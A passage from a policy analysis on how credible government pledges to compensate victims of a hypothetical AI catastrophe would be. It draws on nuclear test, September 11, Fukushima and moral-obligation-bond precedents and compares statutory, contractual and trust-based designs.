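Congress then tried a more permanent solution. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a uranium-mining state, proposed a ten-year, $655 million appropriation that would pay claims without an annual vote, up to a maximum each year. The first year's maximum was $172 million, and the money ran out before the year ended. GAO's *Radiation Exposure Compensation* (2003) cited official forecasts of a further shortfall of $72 million to $87 million over the next three years. Removing the annual vote had helped, but the yearly maximum could still leave approved claims unpaid.

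Inflation also reduced the value of the promised payment. A downwinder still received $50,000 in 2024, although prices had more than doubled since 1990. The Act expired that June, and the Justice Department stopped accepting new claims. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. Congress also raised the downwinders' payment to $100,000 and extended eligibility to people who had lived near radioactive waste sites in Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee. Republicans held all eight Senate seats in those states, and the bill passed the Senate only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so its sponsors had good reason to consider what those senators wanted.

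By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department had approved over 14,000 of the more than 67,000 claims filed under the revived law and awarded over $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). The programme expires again at the end of 2028, according to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*. A downwinder who develops cancer in 2030 will be able to claim only if a later Congress renews it.

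### The September 11 fund

Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability and created a compensation fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Claimants gave up most of their rights to sue, and Congress put no limit on what the fund could pay. This was close to the bargain in the AI test case, except that Congress provided the money when it made the promise.

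That fund closed in 2004. Thousands of rescue workers and residents later fell ill after breathing the dust at the site, and in 2011 Congress opened a second fund, this time with a ceiling. In 2015 it raised the total to $7.375 billion.

In February 2019 Rupa Bhattacharyya, the Special Master who decided the fund's claims, announced that the remaining $2.375 billion would not be enough. AARP reported that the fund would pay half the normal award to people who had applied by 1 February and 30 percent to those who applied later. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* lists her reasons for the rising cost, including more cancers, more deaths, and more claims from people who had not been rescue workers. The people facing cuts were no less deserving than earlier claimants, but would receive less because they had become ill or applied later.

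Congress responded within months. On 11 June, Bhattacharyya testified to a House subcommittee alongside sick rescue workers. One of them, the retired police detective Luis Alvarez, died of cancer 18 days later. The House passed a new bill by 402 votes to 12 on 12 July and exempted it from a budget rule that would have required matching savings. The Senate approved it by 97 to 2. The law is named after Alvarez and two other responders who had died, and it provides "such sums as may be necessary" through fiscal year 2092.

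*Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* (September 2019) reported that the fund had restored the $193.7 million it had withheld. Nobody had waited more than about seven months for the rest of an award. By the end of August, the fund had awarded almost $5.6 billion to 23,850 people.

### Fukushima

Japan's 1961 law on nuclear compensation makes the operator of a reactor liable without limit, even if it was not at fault. At the time of the Fukushima accident, the operator had to have insurance or similar security of ¥120 billion (roughly $1.5 billion) for each plant. Under Article 16, if damage exceeds this security and the government considers help necessary, the government is to give the operator the help it needs to pay victims, but only as far as the Diet, Japan's parliament, approves.

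This wording is about as loose as the Price-Anderson pledge. It promises aid to the company rather than compensation to victims, and both the government and the Diet have to agree. The provision also had an expiry date, which the Diet had moved from the end of 2009 to the end of 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*.

The accident began on 11 March 2011, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, soon faced claims far above its security. TEPCO started making provisional payments to evacuated households that spring. On 3 August the Diet voted to create a body to finance the rest, under a statute available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011). The money moves as follows:

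1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which it can cash when it needs money.
2. The corporation passes the money to TEPCO.
3. TEPCO pays the victims.
4. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators make yearly contributions to the corporation, which uses them to repay the government.

The government charges no interest, so taxpayers bear the interest cost. While the Diet was considering the bill, the ruling party and the opposition rewrote it to establish the government's responsibility for compensation. Insurance Journal (2011) noted it was unclear whether the change would make the government pay more or TEPCO pay less.

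The Japan Times (2014) reported that by May 2014 the corporation had helped TEPCO cover trillions of yen in compensation. The Diet was then also giving the corporation the task of helping to dismantle the plant. The compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, or about $90 billion at late-2010s exchange rates.

Electricity customers bear most of the final cost. The left-wing Japan Press Weekly predicted in 2011 that power companies would treat their contributions as a business expense and recover them from customers, so that victims would help pay for their own compensation. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had already accepted in parliament that electricity charges would include the cost. The government therefore acted mainly as a lender, and repayment will take decades. An electricity company can pass on the cost because its customers have few alternatives. An AI developer whose model had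 caused a disaster might lose its customers to rivals, and an industry-wide charge would work only if people kept buying AI services at the higher price.

The Diet also had practical reasons to help TEPCO, which supplied power to greater Tokyo and had thousands of staff trying to control the damaged reactors. If the Diet had let the company fail, the government would have had to find someone else to do both jobs.

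### Promises to bondholders

Many American state constitutions require voter approval before the state borrows. In 1960 New York began avoiding this rule with the moral obligation bond. A public agency issues the bond and keeps a reserve to protect investors. If the reserve runs low, officials report the shortfall, and the legislature has stated that it intends to consider making up the difference. Because the legislature has no legal duty to pay, the bond does not count as state debt.

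New York's Urban Development Corporation, which built housing, had sold about $1 billion of these bonds by February 1975. That month it failed to repay roughly $100 million of short-term notes. The legislature arranged new finance for the corporation's unfinished buildings, and the noteholders received their money within months. The corporation never missed a payment on its long-term bonds, but the default frightened lenders, and other New York agencies then had trouble borrowing.

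In 2010 Rhode Island's development agency issued $75 million of moral obligation bonds for 38 Studios, a video game company owned by the retired baseball star Curt Schilling. The company went bankrupt in 2012. The Associated Press (2014) reported that in May 2014 the state still owed $87 million including interest, and some legislators wanted to refuse to pay. Voters had never approved the debt, and the investors had known that the state was not legally bound to repay it.

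Credit ratings show that investors thought a promise with no legal force was only slightly less safe than a binding one. Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, gave Rhode Island's own bonds Aa2, its third-highest grade. It gave Aa3, one step lower, to debt that the state had agreed to pay only if the legislature voted the money. The 38 Studios bonds started at A2, two steps below that. Moody's cited the likelihood that the legislature would pay, but also considered how essential the project was and how new the company was, according to The Ocean State Current's *38 Studios Bonds*, which quotes its reasons.

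When legislators began to waver, Moody's cut the bonds by two more steps to Baa1, according to The Bond Buyer's *Moody's downgrades to Baa1 from A2 Rhode Island 38 Studios bonds*. It also put the state's other debt under review. Moody's said that "selectivity regarding which obligations to honor" made it doubt the state's willingness to pay its other debts, Klamkin reported for a local radio station. Richard Licht, the state's director of administration, said that refusing to pay would cost the state more in future interest than the debt itself. In June 2014 the legislature approved the money for the next year, and it continued to pay after that.

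Nobody knows whether Licht was right. Consultants hired by the state predicted that default could lower its rating to junk, meaning that agencies would consider its debt speculative. Fitch, another rating agency, disagreed but expected some harm, according to The Bond Buyer's *Fitch*. In 2006, Governor Donald Carcieri had refused to pay an earlier moral obligation debt, and Rhode Island's rating did not fall, according to GoLocalProv's *INVESTIGATION*. The legislators of 2014 may have paid to avoid a penalty much milder than they feared.

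### The five cases together

The table uses the 38 Studios bonds for the fifth case.

| Case | Promise | Who held it | Owed | Paid | How late | What moved the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | $150 million and a right to ask for more | Islanders with no vote in US elections | Over $2.3 billion in awards | Most injury awards, almost nothing for land | Over 25 years for Bikini and Enewetak | Need for a new agreement, which brought a separate $700 million |
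| Miners and downwinders | Fixed sums from whatever the fund held | Americans, mostly in western states | $31.8 million of IOUs in 2001 | All of it | Most of a year, or longer | Publicity and senators from affected states |
| September 11 fund | Individual awards from a fund with a ceiling | Rescue workers, residents and families | $193.7 million withheld in 2019 | All of it | Up to seven months | A campaign by sick rescue workers |
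| Fukushima | Aid to the operator if the Diet approved | TEPCO and, through it, residents and businesses | No fixed total | Over ¥10 trillion | Nearly five months until the support law | Need to help victims and keep TEPCO operating |
| 38 Studios | An intention to consider paying | Investors | $87 million in 2014 | Every instalment | No missed payment | Fear of a lower credit rating |

By the measure in the first section, a promised dollar turned out to be worth about 98 cents to the September 11 claimants whose awards the fund had cut, and less than half a cent to the people of Bikini.

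Five cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations. They are also famous, and were chosen because each promise came under strain. Agencies have repaid many moral obligation bonds without a dispute, and some claimants have surely gone unpaid without attracting attention, so the share of promises kept and the average delay in the table are weak evidence about promises in general. Changes within a single case are more informative because the claimants and the cause of their losses stay the same.

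### Wording

The Marshall Islands outcome closely matched the wording of the promise. Congress paid the $150 million it had agreed to, and for more than 20 years it has declined to act on a petition it had never agreed to grant. But the weak promises in Japan and Rhode Island led to full or nearly full payment. Congress also compensated the victims of the Texas City and Teton Dam disasters without having promised anything.

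Funding rules predict delays more reliably than eligibility rules do. In 2000, nuclear test victims had approved claims, but the fund had no money to pay them. The second September 11 fund had to cut awards as it approached its funding ceiling and restored them once Congress removed the ceiling, although the strength of the victims' cases had not changed.

Even this evidence is limited, because legislatures write the strongest promises for people they already want to help. The open-ended appropriation of 2019 secured the rescue workers' money for decades, but it passed because the workers had overwhelming support. A bill with the same wording for unpopular claimants might have failed. Congress may also have felt freer to refuse the Marshall Islands because it regarded the 1986 settlement as final.

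### Organised claimants

Good organisation helped the rescue workers, but it did not get the Marshallese their awards. The Marshallese had a national government to speak for them, a tribunal that had examined their claims, and lawyers including a former Solicitor General, who had represented the federal government in the Supreme Court. The American miners and downwinders had campaigned for decades, but their programme still expired in 2024.

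Organising probably helps victims most when politicians have another reason to listen, and it takes time. Most September 11 responders belonged to police forces, fire departments or unions before they became ill, so they did not have to find one another. The victims of an AI failure might take longer to organise, because they might have nothing in common except the model that harmed them.

### Votes

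The clearest evidence that voting power matters comes from the two nuclear test programmes. The Tribunal modelled its payments for illness on the American scheme, with a similar list of diseases and no need to prove the cause. In 2001, after about a year, Congress provided $31.8 million to pay the American IOUs. The Marshallese petition before Congress at the time included $15.7 million of unpaid awards for illness, about half as much, but Congress did not grant it.

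This comparison rules out several other explanations. The Marshallese illness awards were smaller in total, arose from the same kind of weapons testing, and did not depend on the disputed land valuations. The remaining differences are that the Marshallese could not vote in American elections and had signed a final settlement. Votes probably mattered, because the pattern continued after 2001 with claims that no settlement covered. Congress kept adding groups of Americans to its own scheme, while a 2023 proposal to expand it left out the islanders, judging by the headline of PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023). But the settlement gave the State Department a respectable reason to refuse, and no one can know what Congress would have done without it.

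Most AI victims in the test case would be American voters, which would make them more like the downwinders than the islanders. But even the downwinders' payments lost more than half their value to inflation, and at times there was no programme to apply to.

### Something the government still needs

As the section on time inconsistency explained, governments that need future loans have a reason to repay past ones. Rhode Island fits that theory, apart from the refusal in 2006. The Marshall Islands case suggests that needs other than loans can also give a government a reason to pay. The islanders received their largest sum in decades when the United States wanted to renew an agreement with them, rather than when the Tribunal ruled in their favour. Japan had such a need too, because it relied on TEPCO to keep supplying electricity.

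The miners and downwinders had little to offer except their votes. The September 11 responders arguably had more, because a government that abandoned sick firefighters could find it harder to recruit new ones. But it would be easy to find something that every successful claimant could offer. An explanation this flexible can fit almost any five cases, so it should not count for much until someone tests it on cases chosen in advance.

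After an AI disaster in 2034, the government would probably still need the developers for military systems, research and perhaps repairing the damage. The victims would have nothing comparable to withhold. As in Japan, the company that caused the accident might have more bargaining power than the people it had harmed. Victims could do well if government aid reached them through the company, but badly if it only kept the company in business.

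### Size

The size of the bill made little visible difference to whether governments paid within the range of these cases, although a larger bill should be harder to pay. Congress capped the September 11 fund at $7.375 billion and then removed the cap, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion over the next decade. Either sum is several times the Marshallese awards that Congress left unpaid. Rhode Island refused to pay one moral obligation debt in 2006 and paid a larger one eight years later.

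The costs of the two American compensation funds also grew slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme for miners and downwinders took more than three decades to approve just under 52,000 claims worth more than $3.3 billion. In the AI test case, $270 billion would fall due at once. Fukushima comes closest, at about a third of that amount, but the state lent most of the money and expected electricity customers to repay it. None of the five legislatures gave victims anything near $270 billion of public money outright. Congress spent far more than that during the pandemic in 2020, but it chose the amounts itself and was not keeping a promise to cover recipients' past losses in full.

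## What would make a pledge to AI victims believable

Congress could make a much stronger promise to AI victims than the bare pledge in the test case. It already makes stronger promises to nuclear contractors, health insurers and sick weapons workers. Each requires legislators to give up money or flexibility they might prefer to keep, and AI raises some problems that did not arise in those programmes.

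### What current proposals offer victims

In 2026 American politicians proposed many ways to make AI safer or developers easier to sue, but they said little about who pays victims when a developer cannot. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, released in June, with titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft has no title on compensation. Its sponsors introduced the frontier AI part in July as the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace* reports.

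By early December, Congress had three serious AI proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three, in which a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The paper doesn't mention government payments to victims in any of the three.

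The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophic harm even if they were not at fault. If several developers had contributed to a model, for example because one had fine-tuned another's work, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The bill doesn't cap liability, so victims would not have to give up claims in exchange for a pledge. But it also doesn't create a compensation fund or require developers to carry insurance. In the test case, victims could claim all $300 billion from the developers but would collect only as much as the developers had. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would also give victims someone to sue, by treating frontier models as products and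 their developers as manufacturers.

Other proposals try to enlarge the pool of private money. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. In the test case, those companies might owe up to $270 billion just after a disaster that had probably damaged their business, and nobody would cover their share if they failed.

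Catastrophe bonds would provide the money in advance. In the version Reti and Weil (2026) describe in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, investors put money into a separate legal entity and the developer pays them a high return each year. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money and the investors lose it. Reti and Weil estimate that five leading developers could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is less than 2 percent of the $270 billion.

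Two proposals would make the government an insurer. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a scheme similar to Price-Anderson, with a pricing model and government oversight. Its value to victims would depend on which version of the Price-Anderson Act it copied, because the current version no longer gives large reactors an enforceable indemnity. Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which the government would indemnify developers in return for a compulsory fee. That promise could be enforceable, but the government would be making it to developers, not to victims.

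### Seven forms of promise

The table ranks seven forms from weakest to strongest, with an invented clause for each.

| Form | Sample clause | What it costs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | *Congress believes that victims of an AI catastrophe deserve fair compensation.* | Nothing |
| Promise to act | *Congress will pass the laws it considers necessary to compensate victims.* | Some embarrassment if it does nothing |
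| Duty to pay, subject to appropriations | *The Secretary shall pay valid claims above the cap, subject to the availability of appropriations.* | Little, since it still chooses the amount |
| Duty to pay, with a right to sue | *The United States shall pay valid claims above the cap. An unpaid claimant may sue, and the Judgment Fund shall pay the judgment.* | Control over the amount, unless it changes the law |
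| Contract for each licence or training run | *In return for this fee, the United States will pay anyone whom the resulting model harms, whatever a later statute provides.* | The power to withdraw cover it has already sold |
| Standing appropriation | *This section makes an appropriation of all sums needed to pay valid claims, available until spent.* | The annual vote, and a large estimate in the budget |
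| Money in trust | *The trustee shall hold this fund outside the Treasury and pay victims without further action by Congress.* | Money now, for a disaster that may never happen |

A contract and a standing appropriation protect victims against different failures. If Congress wanted to abandon the promise in 2031, it could repeal a standing appropriation fairly easily but would find it much harder to cancel a contract that developers had already paid for. If Congress were deadlocked in 2035, the standing appropriation would pay victims at once, while victims with a contract might have to sue and wait for a judgment. The table ranks the appropriation higher because Congress finds it easier to do nothing than to repeal a promise openly, but a careful drafter would use both.

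The contract leaves Congress the least flexibility. If Congress learned in 2030 that the terms were too generous, it could change them only for models that developers had not yet trained. A "shall pay" statute would let Congress correct such a mistake at any time before the disaster, which is useful when nobody knows what an AI disaster will look like. But Congress could also use that freedom to save money at the victims' expense.

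Money in trust gives victims the most security, but it is very expensive if it comes from investors. Reti and Weil assume that investors in AI catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, and would want that 2 percent back plus four to six times as much again for taking an unfamiliar risk. The developer's annual cost is therefore

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Cover of $270 billion would cost $27 billion to $38 billion a year. Payments over seven years would total at least $189 billion, and investors would keep all of it even if no disaster happened.

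The trust could instead hold Treasury bonds, as the body that financed the Fukushima claims held special bonds from the Japanese government. These bonds are also federal promises, but much more reliable ones, because under *Perry* Congress has no power to repudiate them and investors would notice if it tried. A court might give less protection to bonds that the government had given to the trust for free, so the trust should buy them at full price with developers' fees. Buying $270 billion of bonds this way would take many years, so a trust is more realistic as a source of quick first payments.

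### Fees and contracts

Under Trout's programme, a developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. The fee would depend on the size of the run and the estimated odds of various disasters. A government agency would estimate the damage each disaster would do, and independent experts and developers would estimate the odds in a regular survey.

Developers have an obvious reason to understate the odds. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

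ln(share of people who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted on average)

If 30 percent of respondents put the annual risk above one in a thousand, and respondents had predicted on average that 20 percent would, that answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. In theory, respondents get the best expected score by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Trout therefore wants independent experts to outnumber developers, and suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

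The survey would put a price on Congress's promise, which the bare pledge does not. But Trout would spend the fees on public-interest AI programmes, mainly safety research, rather than save them for victims. Developers would choose which research projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more supporters. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the matching formula would bring its total to $16 million. The research might prevent a disaster, which would be better than paying for one. If it did not, there would be no reserve for the victims of 2034, and they would need the Treasury to pay.

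The fee would not necessarily create a contract with anyone. Trout notes that it could also be seen as a tax on a harmful activity, and taxpayers get little right to anything in return, as Ephram Nestor's lost pension shows. An official should therefore sign an agreement for each training run stating what the government owes in exchange for the fee, so that the fee counts as a premium.

Even then, an ordinary indemnity would not help victims in the test case. An indemnity is a promise to pay what the developer owes, and the cap means that the developer owes nothing above $30 billion. A government that agreed to indemnify developers for the next $270 billion would have nothing to pay. In 1957 Congress avoided this problem by setting the liability cap at the top of the government's layer. An AI statute could do the same by setting the cap at $300 billion, with the first $30 billion coming from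 the private layers and the rest from the government. Or the agreement could promise the money directly to victims, so that they would not first have to win a judgment against the developer.

The contract would also protect only the victims of one model. If Congress ended the programme in 2031, models that developers had already paid for would keep their cover, but by 2034 most models in use might be newer and have no cover. If the liability cap applied only to covered models, developers would want the programme to continue, and their lobbyists would defend the promise to victims along with the cap. Trout recommends an expiry date for the programme. That date should stop new contracts but leave existing ones in force. Each contract should also cover later versions of the model, since otherwise a routine update could end the cover.

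### Who decides that a disaster has happened

CSIS warns that without a clear definition of the event that triggers payment, "litigation over the trigger will consume the program's first decade." A statute could define the event by the amount of harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months, so many small failures could qualify together. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would use a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, but to block dangerous models rather than to compensate victims.

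In the test case, the government pays only when valid claims exceed $30 billion, so these lower thresholds would rarely matter. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests that a definition could also specify the technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and things harmed. Such conditions would help an insurer estimate its risk, but each would give a reluctant government another reason not to pay. They could also exclude victims if the 2034 disaster involved a kind of failure that nobody had thought of in 2027.

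Someone also has to certify the event. Under the terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury Secretary does this. That arrangement would be risky for AI victims, because the Secretary would belong to the government that owed the money and could avoid paying $270 billion by declining to certify the event.

A safer rule would make the liability cap and the government's payment depend on the same certificate. If the Secretary refused to certify the event, the cap would not apply and victims could sue the developers for their full losses. The developers would then have a strong reason to demand certification, and the money to pursue it in court. This would help less if the responsible developer were bankrupt, so any claimant should also be able to ask a court for the certificate. The statute could treat the event as certified unless the government objected within, say, 60 days.

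Reti and Weil discuss a similar problem for bonds. Investors could release the money after a court award, which is accurate but slow, or after a measurable event, which is fast but may not match the real damage. They suggest that the measurable event should move the money into escrow and a court should later confirm who receives it. A government programme could start paying for medical care and housing after the measurable event, and leave larger claims until the court had ruled.

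### Causes, victims and ceilings

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about an AI model's design and training. Its model bill therefore removes the need to prove fault and rules out the defence that the AI model acted on its own. Victims would still have to show that the AI model caused the harm. If terrorists used one to plan a biological attack, the developer could argue that they would have succeeded without it.

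A court could decide that point once, for everyone, when it certified the event. Each victim would then only have to show that the event caused their loss. For illness, Congress could use a presumption like the one it gave people who lived downwind of nuclear tests. Anyone who caught the engineered disease in a certain area and period would qualify. This would pay a few people the attack hadn't harmed, but would save the others years of argument. A presumption would work badly for lost business, because a company could blame an AI failure for a bad year it would have had anyway.

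A pledge could also expire before the harm occurs. Under a special rule in the model bill, developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, are liable for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. If the model that failed in 2034 had been published in 2027, that rule would no longer apply, and a government promise that depended on the developer's liability under it would have expired too.

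Future victims cannot sign a contract, so Congress could appoint a trustee to sign for them. The developers and the government would then need the trustee's consent to weaken the agreement, and the trustee could sue as soon as Congress tried to cancel it, without waiting for a disaster. The trustee would need a fixed term and a budget from the fees, or a later president could appoint someone who would never object.

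Unlike the soldiers' life insurance in *Lynch*, AI losses have no natural limit. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 59 times the government's share in the test case. The total depends heavily on which losses count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property damage. Much of the rest came from the fear that followed. They also estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars.

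A promise to compensate businesses for every lost sale would be almost unlimited. Congress could instead cover deaths, injuries and damaged property, plus lost wages up to a fixed sum per person. The statute would still need a cap on total payments for each event and a rule for dividing the money if claims exceeded it. If Congress cared most about households, the rule could put claims for injuries and homes ahead of reimbursements to insurers.

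### Three designs for the test case

The table below uses the credibility formula from the first section to compare a bare pledge, a "shall pay" statute with a right to sue, and a contract that covers only $100 billion but is backed by a standing appropriation. The chances, shares and waits are all assumptions. For comparison, the first row shows relief that Congress might vote without a prior promise.

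| Design | Promised ($ billion) | Chance of payment | Share paid | Wait (years) | Value at 3% ($ billion) | Value at 10% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, relief of $60 billion | – | 90% | – | 2 | 51 | 45 |
| Bare pledge | 270 | 90% | 30% | 2 | 69 | 60 |
| "Shall pay" with a right to sue | 270 | 90% | 55% | 5 | 115 | 83 |
| Contract and standing appropriation | 100 | 97% | 95% | 2 | 87 | 76 |

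The bare pledge's 30 percent share is a little above the 22 percent from the earlier model because the pledge adds some political pressure. The 55 percent for the "shall pay" statute is an average. If Congress pays anything, victims have a 42 percent chance of full payment. In the remaining cases they receive 22 cents on the dollar, because Congress has closed the courts to them or pushed them into low settlements.

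On these numbers, the larger, more doubtful promise is worth more than the safer $100 billion contract. The difference is $28 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only $7 billion for people who discount at 10 percent because they have to borrow. This ranking depends heavily on the chance that the larger promise is paid in full. The contract would be worth more if that chance were below about 25 percent at the 3 percent rate, or below about 36 percent at the 10 percent rate. No legislature in the previous section faced a bill of this size, so a reasonable person could put the chance above or below either threshold.

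The contract is worth $87 billion, but only about $36 billion more than the relief victims would have received without it (first row). A $50 billion contract would be worth about $43 billion, less than that relief. That smaller contract could leave victims worse off if legislators treated it as a final settlement, as the State Department did with the Marshall Islanders.

A family might still prefer the smaller promise, because a total loss can do lasting damage that a later windfall would not repair. Split in proportion to all claims, the $100 billion would cover 37 cents of each dollar. If households held $100 billion of the claims and were paid first, they could recover almost everything, but businesses and insurers would get nothing. A small, certain sum is therefore much better for some victims than you would expect from the totals.

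Congress could also combine the two, promising the first $100 billion by contract, with a standing appropriation, and the other $170 billion under a "shall pay" statute. Even if the second part had only a 30 percent chance of being paid, a package due in five years would be worth about $131 billion today, discounted at 3 percent a year. The two promises should be legally separate, so that a later Congress could cancel the larger one without touching the contract.

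If the government expected to lose 2 percent of the $100 billion each year, as Reti and Weil assume for their bonds, a fair fee for the contract would be $2 billion a year for the whole industry. That is 40 times what they think five developers might plausibly pay for bonds at first. After seven years, the fees would have brought in $14 billion before interest, so even if the Treasury had saved every dollar, it would have to find most of the $100 billion elsewhere.

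### Would developers take less care?

In the test case, a firm promise to victims would give developers no new reason to be careless. The cap keeps what they and their insurers pay at $30 billion, whether Congress compensates the victims fully or not at all. A firm promise might also lead to stricter supervision, since a government that definitely owed $270 billion would have more reason to prevent the disaster.

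The price of the cover matters more. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged carelessness. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers reduced harm in some cases but not in others, depending partly on whether companies could pay for the damage they caused. A risk-based fee like the one in Trout's programme should do less harm than a subsidy.

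The cap is harder to defend. In the paper on catastrophic losses, Trout argues that a cap need not reduce care, because no company can lose more than it has. If the law set the cap well above what developers have and made them insure up to it, they would have more at stake than with unlimited liability and no insurance. By this standard, the $30 billion cap in the test case is too low for a developer that could pay $100 billion. Trout also thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mainly reduce AI development without making it more careful.

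Friedman considers making the responsible company use up all its own money before anyone else contributes. That would keep it careful but could also bankrupt the company best placed to stop further harm. One alternative is a loan that the company repays over time. A government could likewise pay victims promptly and recover the money from the developer later, if the statute's cap allowed it.

### Promises that are too large to keep

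A government would probably repudiate an unlimited promise as soon as it became expensive. A maximum for each event would help, and so would an agreed way to pay slowly. The contract could let the Treasury pay in ten equal yearly instalments, with 3 percent interest, whenever claims exceeded a certain amount. A government in a recession could then delay payment without breaking its word. To a family that discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, the instalments would be worth 72 cents for each dollar owed, which is a substantial loss but still far better than the part payment in the earlier model.

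Some disasters would cause losses far greater than a limited promise could cover. If an AI-designed disease caused $16 trillion of losses, the $100 billion contract would cover about 0.6 cents of each dollar lost. The money might still pay for urgent care, but it could not compensate people in any ordinary sense.

A state destroyed by a disaster could not keep any promise to pay. A trust would fail too, because victims would need working banks to receive its money and courts to enforce its terms. Trout accepts that governments cannot pay for existential risks, but the indemnity fee could still encourage safety, because developers would pay it before the disaster and would have to make their models safer to lower it. For this kind of risk, spending the fees on safety research, as Trout proposes, also makes more sense than saving them, since nobody would be left to claim the reserve.
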